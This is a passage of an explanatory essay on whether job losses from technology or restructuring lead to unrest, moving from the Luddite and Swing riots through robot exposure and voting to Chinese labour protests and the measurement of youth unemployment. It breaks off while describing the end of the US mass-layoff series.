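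Fitzwilliam, the king's representative in the West Riding of Yorkshire, where the Luddites had killed Horsfall, was much calmer. In his *Report of Luddite activity in Yorkshire, 1812*, a letter to Sidmouth dated 25 July, he accepted that groups were plotting mischief but was confident that the country was not in the alarming state people supposed. Historians still argue about how close the movement came to insurrection. Sidmouth had a reason to prefer the more alarming view because he wanted new powers. Parliament soon let magistrates search houses for arms and break up meetings more easily.

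Parliament had already made frame-breaking a capital crime in March 1812. Until then, the maximum penalty had been transportation to a penal colony. Ryder knew people would be less willing to inform on neighbours who might hang, but thought the deterrent was worth it. Attacks in Nottinghamshire had started to subside before the law passed, while those in Yorkshire and Lancashire got worse after it. The authorities executed 17 men in 1813, including Horsfall's killers, and the movement then faded, with smaller outbreaks until 1816. The executions may have helped, but the government had also repealed the trade orders in 1812, and there is no comparison that would separate the effects of the two.

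### Captain Swing and the threshing machine

The evidence that machines themselves cause unrest is much stronger for the Swing riots, which began in Kent in August 1830. Threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks, provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine increased each worker's output about fivefold, and a water-powered one about tenfold. Between 1830 and 1832 there were more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on officials across 45 counties. Threatening letters were often signed "Captain Swing", an imaginary figure.

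Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. No register of the machines existed, so they searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes, either for farms that came with a machine or from manufacturers who listed their customers. They added machines mentioned in government farm surveys and compared the combined data with a database of riots across 9,674 parishes.

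The chance of a riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 per cent in parishes with one. Each additional machine was associated with between 0.35 and 0.39 more riots, after allowing for population density, the share of farm workers and distance from the first riot. The average parish had 0.31 riots.

The link between threshing machines and unrest could still be coincidence. Farmers might also have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth needed a factor that affected machine purchases but had no other connection with rioting, and they chose soil. Early machines could thresh only wheat at a profit, and wheat was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay. Machines were about half as common in parishes made up entirely of heavy soil as in those with none. The two kinds of parish were alike in poor relief,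 population density, occupations and the share of land under cereals, and had about the same amount of unrest before 1830.

A parish with only heavy soil had about 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with none. If soil affected riots only through machines, each recorded machine caused about 6.4 riots (0.218 ÷ 0.034). The true effect per machine is probably smaller, because the records miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspaper advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of them. If the records caught only about one machine in nine everywhere, the effect would be about 0.7 riots per machine, still more than twice the average number of riots per parish.

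Threshing machines explain the location of the Swing riots better than their timing. Farmers had been buying the machines at a faster rate since 1810, but light-soil parishes, where they were more common, saw no more unrest than others until 1830, when a poor harvest coincided with news of revolutions in France and Belgium. Places closer to the first riot also had more unrest, as one would expect if people join when they see others doing so.

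The effect was weaker where labourers could find other work. Caprettini and Voth found that in the half of parishes closest to one of 15 manufacturing centres, a machine was associated with only a third as many extra riots as in the more distant half. They explain this with the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" and "voice": people who could leave for a factory town did so, and people who could not were more likely to riot. Machines were also associated with more riots where landowners had enclosed common land, on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive because they had to use simple correlations, as the soil method lacks the statistical power to work on half the parishes at a time.

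The government blamed the Swing riots on lenient local authorities. In October 1830 judges in Kent gave machine breakers four days in prison, although the law allowed seven years' transportation, and some magistrates advised farmers to fix wages or put their machines away. Viscount Melbourne, who became home secretary in November, offered £500 for the capture of each arsonist, ten times the reward for a Luddite. He also sent London police officers to the countryside and set up special courts to try rioters quickly. In all, courts jailed 644 people and transported 481, and 19 were hanged.

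Melbourne spent little on spies. Bend attributes this to a scandal in 1817, when a newspaper exposed a government agent known as Oliver who had mixed with radicals in the months before a failed rising. Secret-service spending averaged £67 a month during Swing, compared with £372 during the first part of the Luddite attacks, although the Luddite figure probably includes wartime work abroad.

### Robots and votes

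Industrial robots have displaced factory workers in the United States and Europe since the 1990s, and few of those workers have rioted. Researchers have instead looked for a reaction in elections.

Frey and colleagues studied the 2016 US presidential election. They measured a local area's exposure to robots by multiplying each industry's share of local jobs by the national rise in robots per thousand workers in that industry between 2011 and 2015, and adding up the results. If a tenth of an area's workers were in an industry that added eight robots per thousand workers, and the other industries added none, the area's exposure would be 0.8, about the average. They compared exposure with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties.

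Robot-heavy areas differ from others in many ways, so Frey and colleagues controlled for education, age, ethnicity, unemployment, manufacturing, Chinese imports and differences between states. They also recalculated exposure using each area's mix of industries in 1980, which recent economic shocks could not have influenced. Their preferred estimate is that one extra robot per thousand workers added 1.3 percentage points to Donald Trump's gain over the previous Republican candidate. Without the 1980 figures, the estimate is 0.5 points. When they used robot adoption in ten European countries to predict adoption in the United States, the estimate with all the controls was 6.8 points, but it was so imprecise that the true effect could be zero.

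Frey and colleagues' preferred estimate implies that a county with more robots than three quarters of the others would have moved towards Trump by about 0.9 points more than a county with more robots than only a quarter of them. The average Republican gain was 5.9 points, so robots explain a small part of it. Frey and colleagues nevertheless calculate that Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would have voted for Hillary Clinton, making her president, if robot exposure had barely grown after 2011. Trump won each of these states by less than one point, and Michigan by 0.22, which means many other small influences could also have changed the result. Because they compared counties, they could not tell whether the people who switched were the ones who had lost out to robots.

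Automation creates winners and losers in the same town, so comparing regions can miss its effect. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) instead studied individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A voter's current job is a poor guide to their vulnerability, because robots may already have pushed them into a different one. They therefore estimated which occupations each person would probably have held in the labour market as it was before automation, and combined this with how easily machines could do the work in those occupations and how fast the country was adopting robots.

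Anelli and colleagues found that people more exposed to automation were more likely to support the radical right, even after allowing for hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism, fear of losing status and the effects of globalisation. In an earlier working paper, they used robot adoption in other countries to test whether the link was causal and reached a similar result. More exposed people also felt worse off, were less satisfied with government and democracy, and had less confidence in their ability to influence politics. This lack of confidence may help to explain why so few of them demonstrate.

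Displacement need not favour the right. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig suspects that the decline of trade unions is one reason why automation moved voters to the right, and stresses that automation is only one of many causes of the shift. The reaction also extends beyond factory workers. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* links feeling threatened by technology to support for right-wing populist parties among graduates, although people's politics may influence whether they feel threatened.

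### Why unrest has been rare

Technology has destroyed many jobs but caused very few riots. Caprettini and Voth call unrest from technological unemployment a rare event. Even during the Swing riots, about three quarters of the parishes with a recorded threshing machine had no riot. In the twentieth century, railway telegraphers, telephone operators and dockers lost their jobs to machines without any comparable revolt.

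The usual explanation for the calm is that growth, migration and welfare absorbed the shock, so it depended on conditions that might not last. The evidence for growth comes mainly from comparing periods. American manufacturing and schooling were both expanding for much of the twentieth century, and most displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs. In Britain between 1780 and 1840, when both waves of machine-breaking happened, output per worker rose by 46 per cent but real wages rose by only 14 per cent. Working hours rose by about 20 per cent, so hourly pay probably fell.

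Growth cannot be the whole explanation, though. Between 1979 and 2013 American productivity rose by 65 per cent while hourly pay for most workers rose by 8 per cent, yet workers did not form mobs to destroy robots. Caprettini and Voth point to the speed and scale of the losses. Threshing machines removed most of the winter earnings of the largest group of workers in most English counties, whereas computers gradually replaced secretaries and telephone operators, who were a small part of the workforce.

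Threshing machines had a weaker effect on unrest near factory towns, which suggests that the chance to migrate for work reduced it. The effect of welfare is harder to test. England had a system of poor relief in 1830, but Caprettini and Voth lacked the data to control for discontent with it. Relief may have helped to limit unrest in 1826, after rioters destroyed looms in Lancashire. Ministers refused to pay it directly, for fear of setting a precedent, and referred applicants to a charitable committee to which the king gave several thousand pounds. The home secretary, Robert Peel, wrote that he was surprised that little more than £60,000 had averted so much evil. Bend considers the effect of this relief hard to assess because troops and arrests also helped to end the riots.

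Voth still draws a policy lesson from Swing, arguing in an article by the American Economic Association that the more jobs technology destroys, the more a country needs a welfare system to stop people losing too much. Colantone thinks automation makes this affordable. He told Bocconi University that import competition ruined whole industrial districts, while firms that adopt robots tend to be successful and could in principle pay for redistribution.

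Age may also affect whether people who lose out to new technology protest. In the English cases, young people often got the new work. Children made up about half of the textile workforce by the 1830s, and boys helped to run the threshing machines. A handbill that circulated in Manchester in 1812, signed "An Old Weaver", presented children's wages as one of the benefits of machinery. The men who rioted had lost a trade or a season's pay, knew who owned the machine, and lived among others in the same position. Young people who are never hired have no such obvious target and no former workmates to organise with, so slow hiring may produce less protest than dismissals that remove the same number of jobs.

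Wider voting rights are probably another reason why discontent shifted from riots to elections. Few of the Luddites or Swing labourers could vote, and Frey and colleagues wonder whether the Industrial Revolution could have happened if ordinary workers had been able to. Voting takes much less effort and risk than protesting, so people who would not protest may still vote against the government. Workers in countries without competitive elections, such as the millions whom Chinese state firms laid off in the 1990s, do not have that option.

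## Layoffs and labour protest in China since the 1990s

Chinese state and collective firms shed an estimated 27 to 40 million workers in the seven years or so after 1995, according to the sociologist Ching Kwan Lee's *The Liaoyang Strike and the Unmaking of Mao's Working Class*. This is probably the largest loss of jobs that any authoritarian government now in power has survived. The layoffs resulted from government policy, which exposed state firms to competition and let those that lost money dismiss staff or go bankrupt. Workers lost jobs they had expected to keep for life, often along with medical care and part of their pensions.

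The layoffs are evidence of how a government that voters cannot remove behaves when tens of millions of people lose secure work, and of which of those people protest. They had little to do with machines, so they are no guide to how fast technology can destroy jobs.

### Laid off but not unemployed

Firms classed many of these workers as *xiagang*, or "off post". They had no work but stayed on the firm's books and were entitled to a small living allowance. In 1998 the central government told state firms to open re-employment centres, which were to pay the allowance and social insurance contributions for up to three years while workers retrained or looked for another job. The government, the firm and the unemployment insurance funds were to share the cost.

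This arrangement relied on firms that were often close to bankruptcy. At one factory in Liaoyang, an industrial city of 1.8 million people in the north-east, the promised allowances ranged from 104 to 182 yuan a month. Human Rights Watch's *Protest in the Northeast* cites workers' complaints that the firm still owed them money. A furnace technician in the city who had once earned 1,200 yuan a month was repairing shoes on the street.

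The *xiagang* category also kept most joblessness out of the unemployment figures. In 2001 Liaoyang had 80,329 workers off post and 216,892 at their posts, so 27 per cent had no work to do. The official registered unemployment rate was 3.4 per cent.

Unpaid wages also became far more common. Lee cites official trade union figures showing that state and collective firms owed wages to 2.6 million workers in 1993 and to 14 million by 2000. Police recorded 8,700 mass incidents in 1993, 32,000 in 1999 and 58,000 in 2003.

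Workers were the largest group in the 2003 incidents, with 1.66 million participants, including pensioners and people who still had jobs. Even if all of them had been laid off, they would have made up only 4 to 6 per cent of the people who had lost their jobs since 1995. Lee thinks the police figures captured only a small part of the unrest, but most laid-off workers probably did not protest in any given year.

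### Liaoyang and Daqing, 2002

The largest protests came in March 2002. Workers at the Liaoyang Ferroalloy Factory had been petitioning officials since 1998 over unpaid wages and pensions, and accused managers of stealing from the firm. The factory went bankrupt in November 2001, after a vote by workers' delegates that plainclothes police supervised. By 2002 it owed some workers two years' pay.

On 11 March Gong Shangwu, a former mayor who chaired the city's legislature, told a television reporter that Liaoyang had no unemployed people. About 17,000 people, most of them laid off, marched that day and the next. Officials met their representatives and the police chief promised not to arrest anyone, so the workers called off the protest. Five days later men in civilian clothes seized one of the protest leaders, Yao Fuxin. On 18 March about 4,000 former Ferroalloy workers marched to demand his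 release, and participants said that as many as 30,000 people from about 20 other factories joined them.

The authorities sealed off streets, arrested four leaders and stopped the Chinese press from reporting the protests. Ferroalloy workers, however, reportedly received half their back wages and part of their severance money, including 2.6 million yuan from the city. According to Lee, two of the leaders went to prison for between four and seven years, while investigators from Beijing looked into the corruption complaints and several officials lost their posts or faced arrest.

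In terms of the participation condition, the payments reduced ordinary protesters' grievances and the prison sentences made leading the protests riskier. After the arrests, the workers sent retired colleagues to the front of the demonstrations because they thought the police were less likely to detain old people.

Job loss alone may not be enough to cause mass protest. In November 2000 the state oil company in Daqing, an oil city further north, offered severance contracts to some 80,000 workers, with payments of up to about 100,000 yuan. Workers later complained that they had had no real choice, but they did not protest in large numbers at once. The company then raised former employees' pension and medical premiums by 46 per cent, and in February 2002 it cancelled a heating subsidy of 3,000 yuan a year. By then many had lost their severance money in failed small businesses. On 1 March some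 3,000 people marched under the banner of an independent union, which Chinese law forbids, and three days later the crowd exceeded 50,000.

The delay of more than a year fits the European evidence that a recent loss leads people to protest, while lasting hardship discourages them. The delay and slogans such as "We don't want to be tricked again!" also suggest that broken promises can matter more than the layoffs themselves.

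Police in Daqing also detained organisers, at least 60 people and perhaps as many as 300. Even so, Human Rights Watch judged the response to the workers restrained compared with the campaigns against the Falun Gong religious movement and people who tried to form political parties. One likely reason is that the constitution describes China as a state led by the working class, which makes it awkward for the Communist Party to crush workers in public.

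### Why protests rarely spread beyond one firm

Liaoyang was unusual because workers from several factories protested together. Far more often, workers from a single plant, or one group of them, protested alone. Lee calls this "cellular activism" and traces it to the way the state had divided workers' interests.

Beijing had handed power over state firms to local governments and managers, so workers blamed them for unpaid wages and pensions. Firms in the same city also fared very differently. Entitlements varied even among people who marched together. A former party secretary of one Liaoyang factory told Lee that some were there over a missing monthly allowance of 180 yuan. Some pensioners wanted an extra 1.8 yuan a month for each year they had worked. A group of retired officials was angry that they received half the 1,800-yuan pension that others of their generation got. Officials could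 settle with one of these groups and leave the rest weaker.

Housing made it easier for laid-off workers to protest but also weakened their motive to do so. State firms housed their employees together, so workers who lost their jobs still lived among their former colleagues and could organise easily, unlike the isolated jobless people in other countries. But during the same years the government let them buy these flats below the market price. Owning a home protected them from destitution and, Lee argues, gave them a stake in the system under which they had lost their jobs.

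Lee does not think fear of repression was the main explanation, but it clearly contributed. The Liaoyang party newspaper listed "making links" between factories as evidence of a crime, and the central authorities told local officials to keep workers in different provinces and industries apart.

Officials continued to distinguish between demands for money and organised opposition. Tong and Lei (2010), in *Chinese Government Learning to Live with Social Protests*, examined 248 large mass incidents between 2003 and 2009. Disputes in state firms were the most common kind, and a third of them ended with some payment. Overall, the authorities tolerated 61 per cent of the incidents, met demands at least partly in 29 per cent, and used force in 4 per cent. The "tolerated" category includes cases in which police detained a few activists and then released them without charge, so the figures understate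 how harsh the response was.

Several conditions behind these protests were specific to state restructuring. The state had promised the jobs and then decided to cut them, so workers knew whom to blame and could quote official promises back to officials. A private company that replaces clerks with software has made no such promise. Tong and Lei argue that disputes with private employers threaten the government less because it is not directly responsible for them. The protesters were also older, mostly in their forties, fifties and sixties in Daqing, so their behaviour is weak evidence about young people who have never been hired. However, the government's method of paying the crowd and jailing the organisers could be used after layoffs of any kind.

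### The export slowdown of the 2010s

A later slowdown in exports let researchers measure how much job loss adds to unrest. China's exports grew by about 18 per cent a year between 1992 and 2008, but manufacturing exports grew by only 3.6 per cent a year between 2013 and 2015. *The Political Economy Consequences of China's Export Slowdown* (Campante, Chor and Li, 2019) compared what followed in 333 prefectures, the administrative units below provinces, which had a median population of about 3.25 million.

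A simple comparison of exports and strikes could mislead because strikes can themselves reduce exports. Automation could also raise exports while displacing workers who then go on strike, which would hide the effect of falling exports on strikes. Campante and colleagues therefore needed a cause of falling exports from outside the prefecture. They used differences in the products that prefectures had specialised in by 2010, because world demand later fell much more for some products than for others.

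For each product, they took the change in trade among countries other than China and gave each prefecture a part of it, in proportion to its share of China's exports of that product in 2010. They added up the results and divided by the number of people of working age:

predicted export shock = Σ (prefecture's share of China's exports of a product in 2010 × change in the rest of the world's trade in that product) ÷ working-age population.

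If a prefecture with 2.5 million people of working age made a tenth of China's exported shoes, and the shoe trade among other countries fell by $5 billion, its predicted loss would be $500 million, or $200 per person of working age. Local workers could not have caused this predicted loss, because it results from a fall in trade among other countries.

They measured unrest with strike records from China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong organisation that searched social media and the news for collective action by workers. An export loss of about $840 per worker, one standard deviation, led to 0.27 more recorded strikes and protests per million workers. This increase was large relative to the median prefecture's 0.96 per million, but it amounted to less than one extra recorded event in a prefecture with 2.5 million workers.

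About half of the increase in strikes came from manufacturing and most of the rest from construction. The additional strikes were over unpaid wages and layoffs, and strikes over other matters did not increase significantly. The increase was concentrated where firms stopped exporting altogether. Export losses in one year did not predict strikes the year before, which supports the conclusion that the losses led to the strikes and not the reverse.

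The same export shock was followed by more strikes where many residents were migrants without local household registration, which limits their access to local social security, and where a larger share of people had been to college. The college finding fits Campante and Chor's earlier work on education and protest. Strikes rose less where the local government had already been spending more on public security per worker, or where more people worked for the government or party. The economists warn against reading these correlations as causes.

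Local leaders reacted within a year. In prefectures with worse export losses, party secretaries, the most powerful officials in a prefecture, put more emphasis on *weiwen*, or stability maintenance, in their annual reports. Spending on public security and social spending both rose, so officials combined repression with concessions. The increases were larger where strikes had grown most and where the secretary was younger and had more of a career to protect. Prefectures with stronger finances favoured social spending, while those with weaker finances favoured security, which suggests that poorer governments turned to policing partly because it cost them less.

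The central government also monitored local leaders and was more likely to replace a prefecture's party secretary after a bad export shock. It usually did this by moving them early to a post of the same rank, which hurt their chances of promotion. Replacement was most likely in prefectures with "excess strikes", meaning more strikes than their export losses and other economic conditions would predict.

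Campante and colleagues conclude that Beijing did not simply punish local officials for bad luck. That gives officials a strong reason to stop workers protesting, whether by settling their claims or by intimidating them, but the study does not establish which of these worked. It also covers only three years, when overall economic growth was still strong.

### What the protest counts can and cannot show

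The police figures that Lee cites end at 87,000 incidents in 2005. For later years, outsiders have had to count for themselves.

China Labour Bulletin's strike map recorded 5,156 labour events from 2012 to 2015, about 60 per cent of them over unpaid wages. Campante and colleagues checked it against the official number of labour disputes sent to mediation or arbitration. The official total was far higher, but the two rose together, and the map was no more likely to over-report events in places with worse export shocks. Comparisons over longer periods are less reliable, because from 2017 the organisation updated its records weekly or twice a week instead of daily. In April 2025 China Labour Bulletin (2025) recorded 134 incidents, up from 103 a year earlier. It closed in June 2025, citing financial difficulties and debt (Arab News, *Hong Kong rights group shuts down after years of advocating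 for workers*, 2025).

Göbel (2019) analysed a much larger set of 74,452 protests of all kinds between June 2013 and June 2016, or about 25,000 a year. Most had fewer than 30 participants, and protesters mainly demanded money. Many protests took place just before the Chinese New Year, when factories close their accounts and migrant workers go home.

The main source today is the *China Dissent Monitor* (2026), which the American organisation Freedom House has compiled since June 2022 from news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media. It recorded 3,704 events in 2024 and 5,343 in 2025. Labour protests rose by 58 per cent between the two years.

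| Source | Period | Protests counted | Share that concerned workers or pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and Lei | 2003–2009 | 248, large ones only | 44% were labour disputes |
| China Labour Bulletin data in Campante and colleagues | 2012–2015 | 5,156, labour only | about 60% over unpaid wages |
| Göbel | June 2013–June 2016 | 74,452 | mostly over money of some kind |
| Freedom House | October–December 2025 | 1,363 | workers led 54% |
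| Freedom House | April–June 2026 | 846 | workers led 24% |

Workers' share of protests varies greatly by season. The Taiwanese journalist 吳賜山 (2026), in *中國「異見」遍地開花！*, reports that workers' share was back up to 44 per cent of 948 events in July to September 2026, and that more than half of the workers' protests took place on building sites. Homeowners, who protest over unfinished flats and management fees, were the largest group in the spring. None of these sources gives a separate figure for layoffs. Chinese workers protest mostly over money an employer owes them, often after the firm has run into trouble, and less over losing the job itself. Freedom House's list of groups does not include young people looking for a first job.

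Censorship hides protests from these counts, and it hides some kinds more than others. In January 2026 Freedom House checked 2,970 posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and found that censors had deleted two thirds of them. They had deleted 80 per cent of the posts about people petitioning the government and 81 per cent of those showing violence against protesters. Ordinary wage disputes are less sensitive, so the data probably overstate workers' share of all protests and understate how often the police use force.

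The totals have also become hard to compare over time. In February 2026 the internet regulator ordered platforms to remove content that "incites negative feelings", and Freedom House estimates that protest posts on Douyin then fell by half. It recorded 846 events that spring, 45 per cent fewer than a year earlier, but attributes much of the fall to the removal campaign. In October 2026, *Keeping China's Labor Misery Off the Record* (Haime, 2026) described a wave of arrests of labour activists and the closure of outlets and accounts that covered workers. The counts therefore don't show whether protest fell, rose or stayed the same during 2026.

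Freedom House also has a political position. The US government originally funded its monitor, though private donors do now, according to Tibetan Review (2026). The monitor's research lead, Kevin Slaten, said that the real number of protests is "much higher than what we capture". Göbel's count supports him, averaging more than four times as many protests a year as Freedom House found in 2025.

### Why leaders trusted growth

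For decades, Chinese officials had good reason to think that a growing economy would absorb displaced workers. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan points out that output per person grew 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, within the working lives of the people now in charge. They had watched one industry after another shrink while most people became richer. Sheehan guesses that they expected AI to follow the same course.

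Export growth helped to keep total employment up despite the layoffs. One estimate cited by Campante and colleagues is that it created 7.5 million jobs a year between 2000 and 2005, or 37.5 million over five years, about as many as the higher estimates of the number of layoffs. But laid-off workers seldom got the new jobs. Export factories were concentrated on the coast, while in Liaoyang, in the north-east, workers as young as 40 could not find jobs. The government had to rely on pensions, allowances and the police to deal with laid-off workers there.

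In 2010, Tong and Lei expected large protests to decline. They saw economic grievances as a by-product of development that further development would cure, and noted that state firms had become rich enough to settle with their employees. The government had also decided to raise the pensions of retired state workers for six years in a row.

Labour protest rose again in the mid-2010s and in 2025, when the economy officially grew by 5 per cent. Freedom House found 79 per cent more worker protests against three large state-owned construction companies in 2025 than in 2024. Tong and Lei had thought that employers of this kind could pay. Freedom House blames a long property slump and weak consumer spending, which the headline growth rate does not show.

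Specialists have also become more worried about AI's effect on jobs. In early 2024 Sheehan asked about a dozen Chinese experts who advise on AI regulation and company policy to rank seven risks from AI over the coming decade. They ranked jobs sixth. When he repeated the exercise in early 2026, they ranked jobs second, almost level with misinformation.

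## How governments count jobless young people

Most governments measure unemployment by interviewing a random sample of households and classifying everyone old enough to work as employed, unemployed or outside the labour force. The rate depends heavily on how they classify people. China's National Bureau of Statistics published a youth unemployment rate of 21.3 per cent for June 2023 and, after it stopped counting students, 14.9 per cent for December.

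### Who counts in China's survey

China's statistics bureau surveys about 340,000 households a month, roughly 250,000 of them in towns and cities, according to its spokesman Fu Linghui (Kankanews, 2023). The American survey gets answers from about 54,000. Chinese interviewers question everyone living in the home, including migrants without local registration, and enter the answers on a device that sends them directly to the bureau. This gives local officials, who may have reasons to distort the figures, fewer chances to change them.

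China also counts anyone with at least an hour of paid work in the survey week as employed, according to the bureau's yearbook. People without work count as unemployed if they have looked for a job in the past three months and could start within two weeks. The ILO's search period is about a month, so China's looser rule should, if anything, raise its unemployment rate.

The bureau surveys about 90,000 rural households a month, but its published monthly rate covers only urban residents, so it leaves out young people in the countryside. A migrant who loses a factory job and goes home to a village drops out of the figures. Zhang Xi (2023), comparing employment statistics in China and four rich countries in *就业监测体系构建与宏观调控*, suspects that such moves are why the overall urban rate barely changes. It stayed close to 5 per cent between January 2017 and July 2023, a period that includes the pandemic,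 with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

Unemployment figures also exclude people who have not looked for work. In China, these include graduates who spend a year or more at home preparing for civil service or postgraduate entrance exams, and "full-time children" who live on their parents' money. People in this position can still have a strong grievance about jobs, as Bangladesh's students did in 2024.

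Until 2018 the main official figure left out even more people, because it covered only those who had registered as jobless at a labour office. It did not count most of Liaoyang's laid-off workers as unemployed. The two measures still cause confusion. Mangmang's *站在2025回头望* quotes a social media user who had been jobless for nearly a year and wondered whether the statistics left them out because they received no benefits. The surveyed rate includes jobless people who keep looking for work, whether or not they receive benefits.

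The government also sets a target for new urban jobs, which is more than 12 million for 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026). Zhang Xi notes that the figure is a running total of people who start work, minus natural attrition such as retirement. It doesn't subtract people who lose their jobs, and a dismissed worker who finds another job adds to it, so the total can grow while employment falls.

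### Recomputing the rate for 2023

Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, obtained the bureau's counts for March 2023 and used them in an article published in English as *ACTUAL youth unemployment rate in China could be twice as high*. Of about 96 million urban people aged 16 to 24, 25.7 million had work and 6.3 million were unemployed. The other 64 million were outside the labour force, including 48 million students. The unemployment rate is 6.3 ÷ (25.7 + 6.3), or 19.7 per cent, which matches the official figure.

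The round numbers the bureau gave the press do not match its published youth unemployment rate. *China's job market remains stable in May* (Xinhua, 2023) reported that more than 33 million young people were in the labour market in May 2023 and some 6 million were looking for work, a rate of about 18 per cent. The published rate was 20.8 per cent (Cheng Si, *Jobs stable in May, but youth still struggling*, 2023), which would require nearly 7 million unemployed in a labour force of 33 million.

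Kang Yi, the head of the bureau, said that the urban population aged 16 to 24 in 2023 included, on average, nearly 62 million students and about 34 million others, according to Kankanews. If 48 million students were outside the labour force, about 14 million were working or looking for work. Excluding them leaves about 18 million non-students in the labour force. This split is rough because it combines March counts with annual averages, and Zhang Dandan may have classified students differently from Kang.

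The effect of excluding students from the unemployment rate depends on how many of the 6.3 million unemployed were students, which the bureau has not published. Excluding them lowers the rate only if students in the labour force were more likely to be jobless than non-students. The rate would fall to 15 per cent if about 3.6 million of the unemployed were students, but rise to 29 per cent if only 1 million were.

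| Calculation for March 2023 | Jobless (millions) | Out of (millions) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone working or looking for work (official method) | 6.3 | 32 | 19.7% |
| Without students, if 3.6 million of the jobless were students | 2.7 | 18 | 15% |
| Without students, if 1 million of the jobless were students | 5.3 | 18 | 29% |
| Official method, plus 16 million non-students not looking for work | 22.3 | 48 | 46.5% |
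| The same 22.3 million as a share of all urban people aged 16 to 24 | 22.3 | 96 | 23% |

Zhang Dandan's widely quoted figure of 46.5 per cent counts as unemployed all 16 million young people who were not studying, working or looking for work. Zhang called it a maximum, because some of them would not have taken a job. Caixin Global's *Did China's Youth Jobless Rate Really Hit 46.5%?* (2023) rightly says that this is not an unemployment rate as most of the world defines it. But the article wrongly describes it as the share of all 16-to-24-year-olds who were neither employed nor in school. That share was at most 23 per cent, which is close to a NEET rate and not far above the 20 per cent that the ILO estimates for the world.

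Many young people who were not looking for work had degrees. Zhang Dandan cites a 2021 household survey in which about three quarters of 17-to-24-year-olds who had left education and were "lying flat", or not working, had been to university or junior college, a share that had been rising since 2017. Caixin Global's *More Young Chinese Are Giving Up on the Job Hunt, Study Says* (2025) reports that the number of young people giving up the search was still rising two years later. The European research on withdrawal suggests that many of these young people will stay away from protests, but the research on education gives officials some reason to keep watching them.

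### The new series and its summer peak

On 15 August 2023 the bureau stopped publishing unemployment rates by age. When it resumed in January 2024, it excluded students from the rate for ages 16 to 24 and added a separate rate for non-students aged 25 to 29. Kang explained that most young people have only just graduated at 24 and do not settle into steady work until their late twenties.

The first new figure, for December 2023, was 14.9 per cent. The rate peaked at 18.9 per cent in August 2025. By that December it had fallen to 16.5 per cent, according to *Disengaged Youth Threaten China's Great Rejuvenation*.

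China's youth unemployment rate fell from 16.3 per cent in April 2026 to 15.6 per cent in May, according to China Daily's *Pro-hiring policies yield jobs* (2026), and to 14.9 per cent in June. *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (Cheng Siwei, 2026) reports that it then rose to 17.9 per cent in July and 18.9 per cent in August, the same as a year earlier. It was 18 per cent in September. The latest figure, for October, is 17.2 per cent, according to TMTPost's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026).

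The rate peaks in August because university graduates start looking for work at the same time. A record 12.7 million students were due to graduate in 2026. Those still looking for a job are counted as unemployed once they leave university, and the rate falls in the autumn as some of them find work or stop searching.

The new method probably makes this jump sharper. The old one counted final-year students as unemployed in the spring if they were already applying for jobs, and the rate rose from 19.7 per cent in March 2023 to 21.3 per cent in June. In 2026 the rate fell over the same months.

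Zhang Xi notes that the bureau, unlike its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan, does not seasonally adjust its rates, so a month's rate can safely be compared only with the same month in other years. The rate of 14.9 per cent in June 2026 was the highest for any June in the new series, according to ChinaTechNews' *China at risk of increased youth joblessness as labour distress spreads* (2026). September's rate was 0.3 points above the 17.7 per cent reported a year earlier in Reuters' *China's youth jobless rate at 17.7 percent in September*. Youth unemployment is therefore rising slowly. In July an economist at the bank ANZ predicted that it would approach 20 per cent during the summer, but it did not.

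The unemployment rate has also risen among 25-to-29-year-olds. Jing Daily's *Unemployment spikes for key Chinese age group as AI use spreads* reports a record 7.7 per cent in spring 2026, and the October figure was 7.3 per cent. The rate for ages 30 to 59 was 3.9 per cent.

The American unemployment rate for ages 16 to 24 was 9.3 per cent in October, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment Rate* (2026). The rate is seasonally adjusted and includes students who work or look for work, so the two countries' figures are only roughly comparable.

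### What flexible employment hides

"Flexible employment" is China's official category for gig, part-time and self-employed work. Mangmang's 2025 article gives the total as 200 million people, while a projection for 2026 puts it at about 320 million. Growth alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference, and the category has no sharp boundary. It can include both a well-paid freelance designer and a graduate who delivers meals because no office will hire them.

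Under the one-hour rule, nearly all young people who do a few hours of paid work a week count as employed. Suppose 100 young people are in the labour force and 20 of them are looking for work, an unemployment rate of 20 per cent. If eight of the 20 start delivering meals for a few hours a week while they keep applying for office jobs, the rate falls to 12 per cent, even though none of the 20 has found the job they wanted.

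The bureau's monthly figures by age give only the unemployment rate, not how many employed young people work short hours or earn less than their education would predict. Campante and Chor found that educated people whose incomes fall short in this way are more likely to protest, though delivery riders lack the shared office or campus where protests are easiest to organise.

Layoff records also miss many flexible workers, because they have no employer who could dismiss them. A platform that needs fewer riders sends each one fewer orders. Spending from the unemployment insurance fund is a useful check on the surveyed rate, but it mainly concerns people with formal jobs. It reached 88.1 billion yuan between January and May 2026, as much as during the pandemic in 2020, although the overall urban unemployment rate in June was only 5 per cent. The fund also pays for retraining and part of some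 workers' wages, so its spending is not a direct measure of how many people are jobless.

### The end of the US mass-layoff series

Household surveys measure how many people are out of work but give little information about which employers dismissed them or why. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) used to collect this information in a separate series on mass layoffs, based on state unemployment insurance records. The series counted an event whenever at least 50 people filed new claims against the same employer within five weeks. For longer layoffs, officials asked the employer for the reason, and automation was one of the possible answers.

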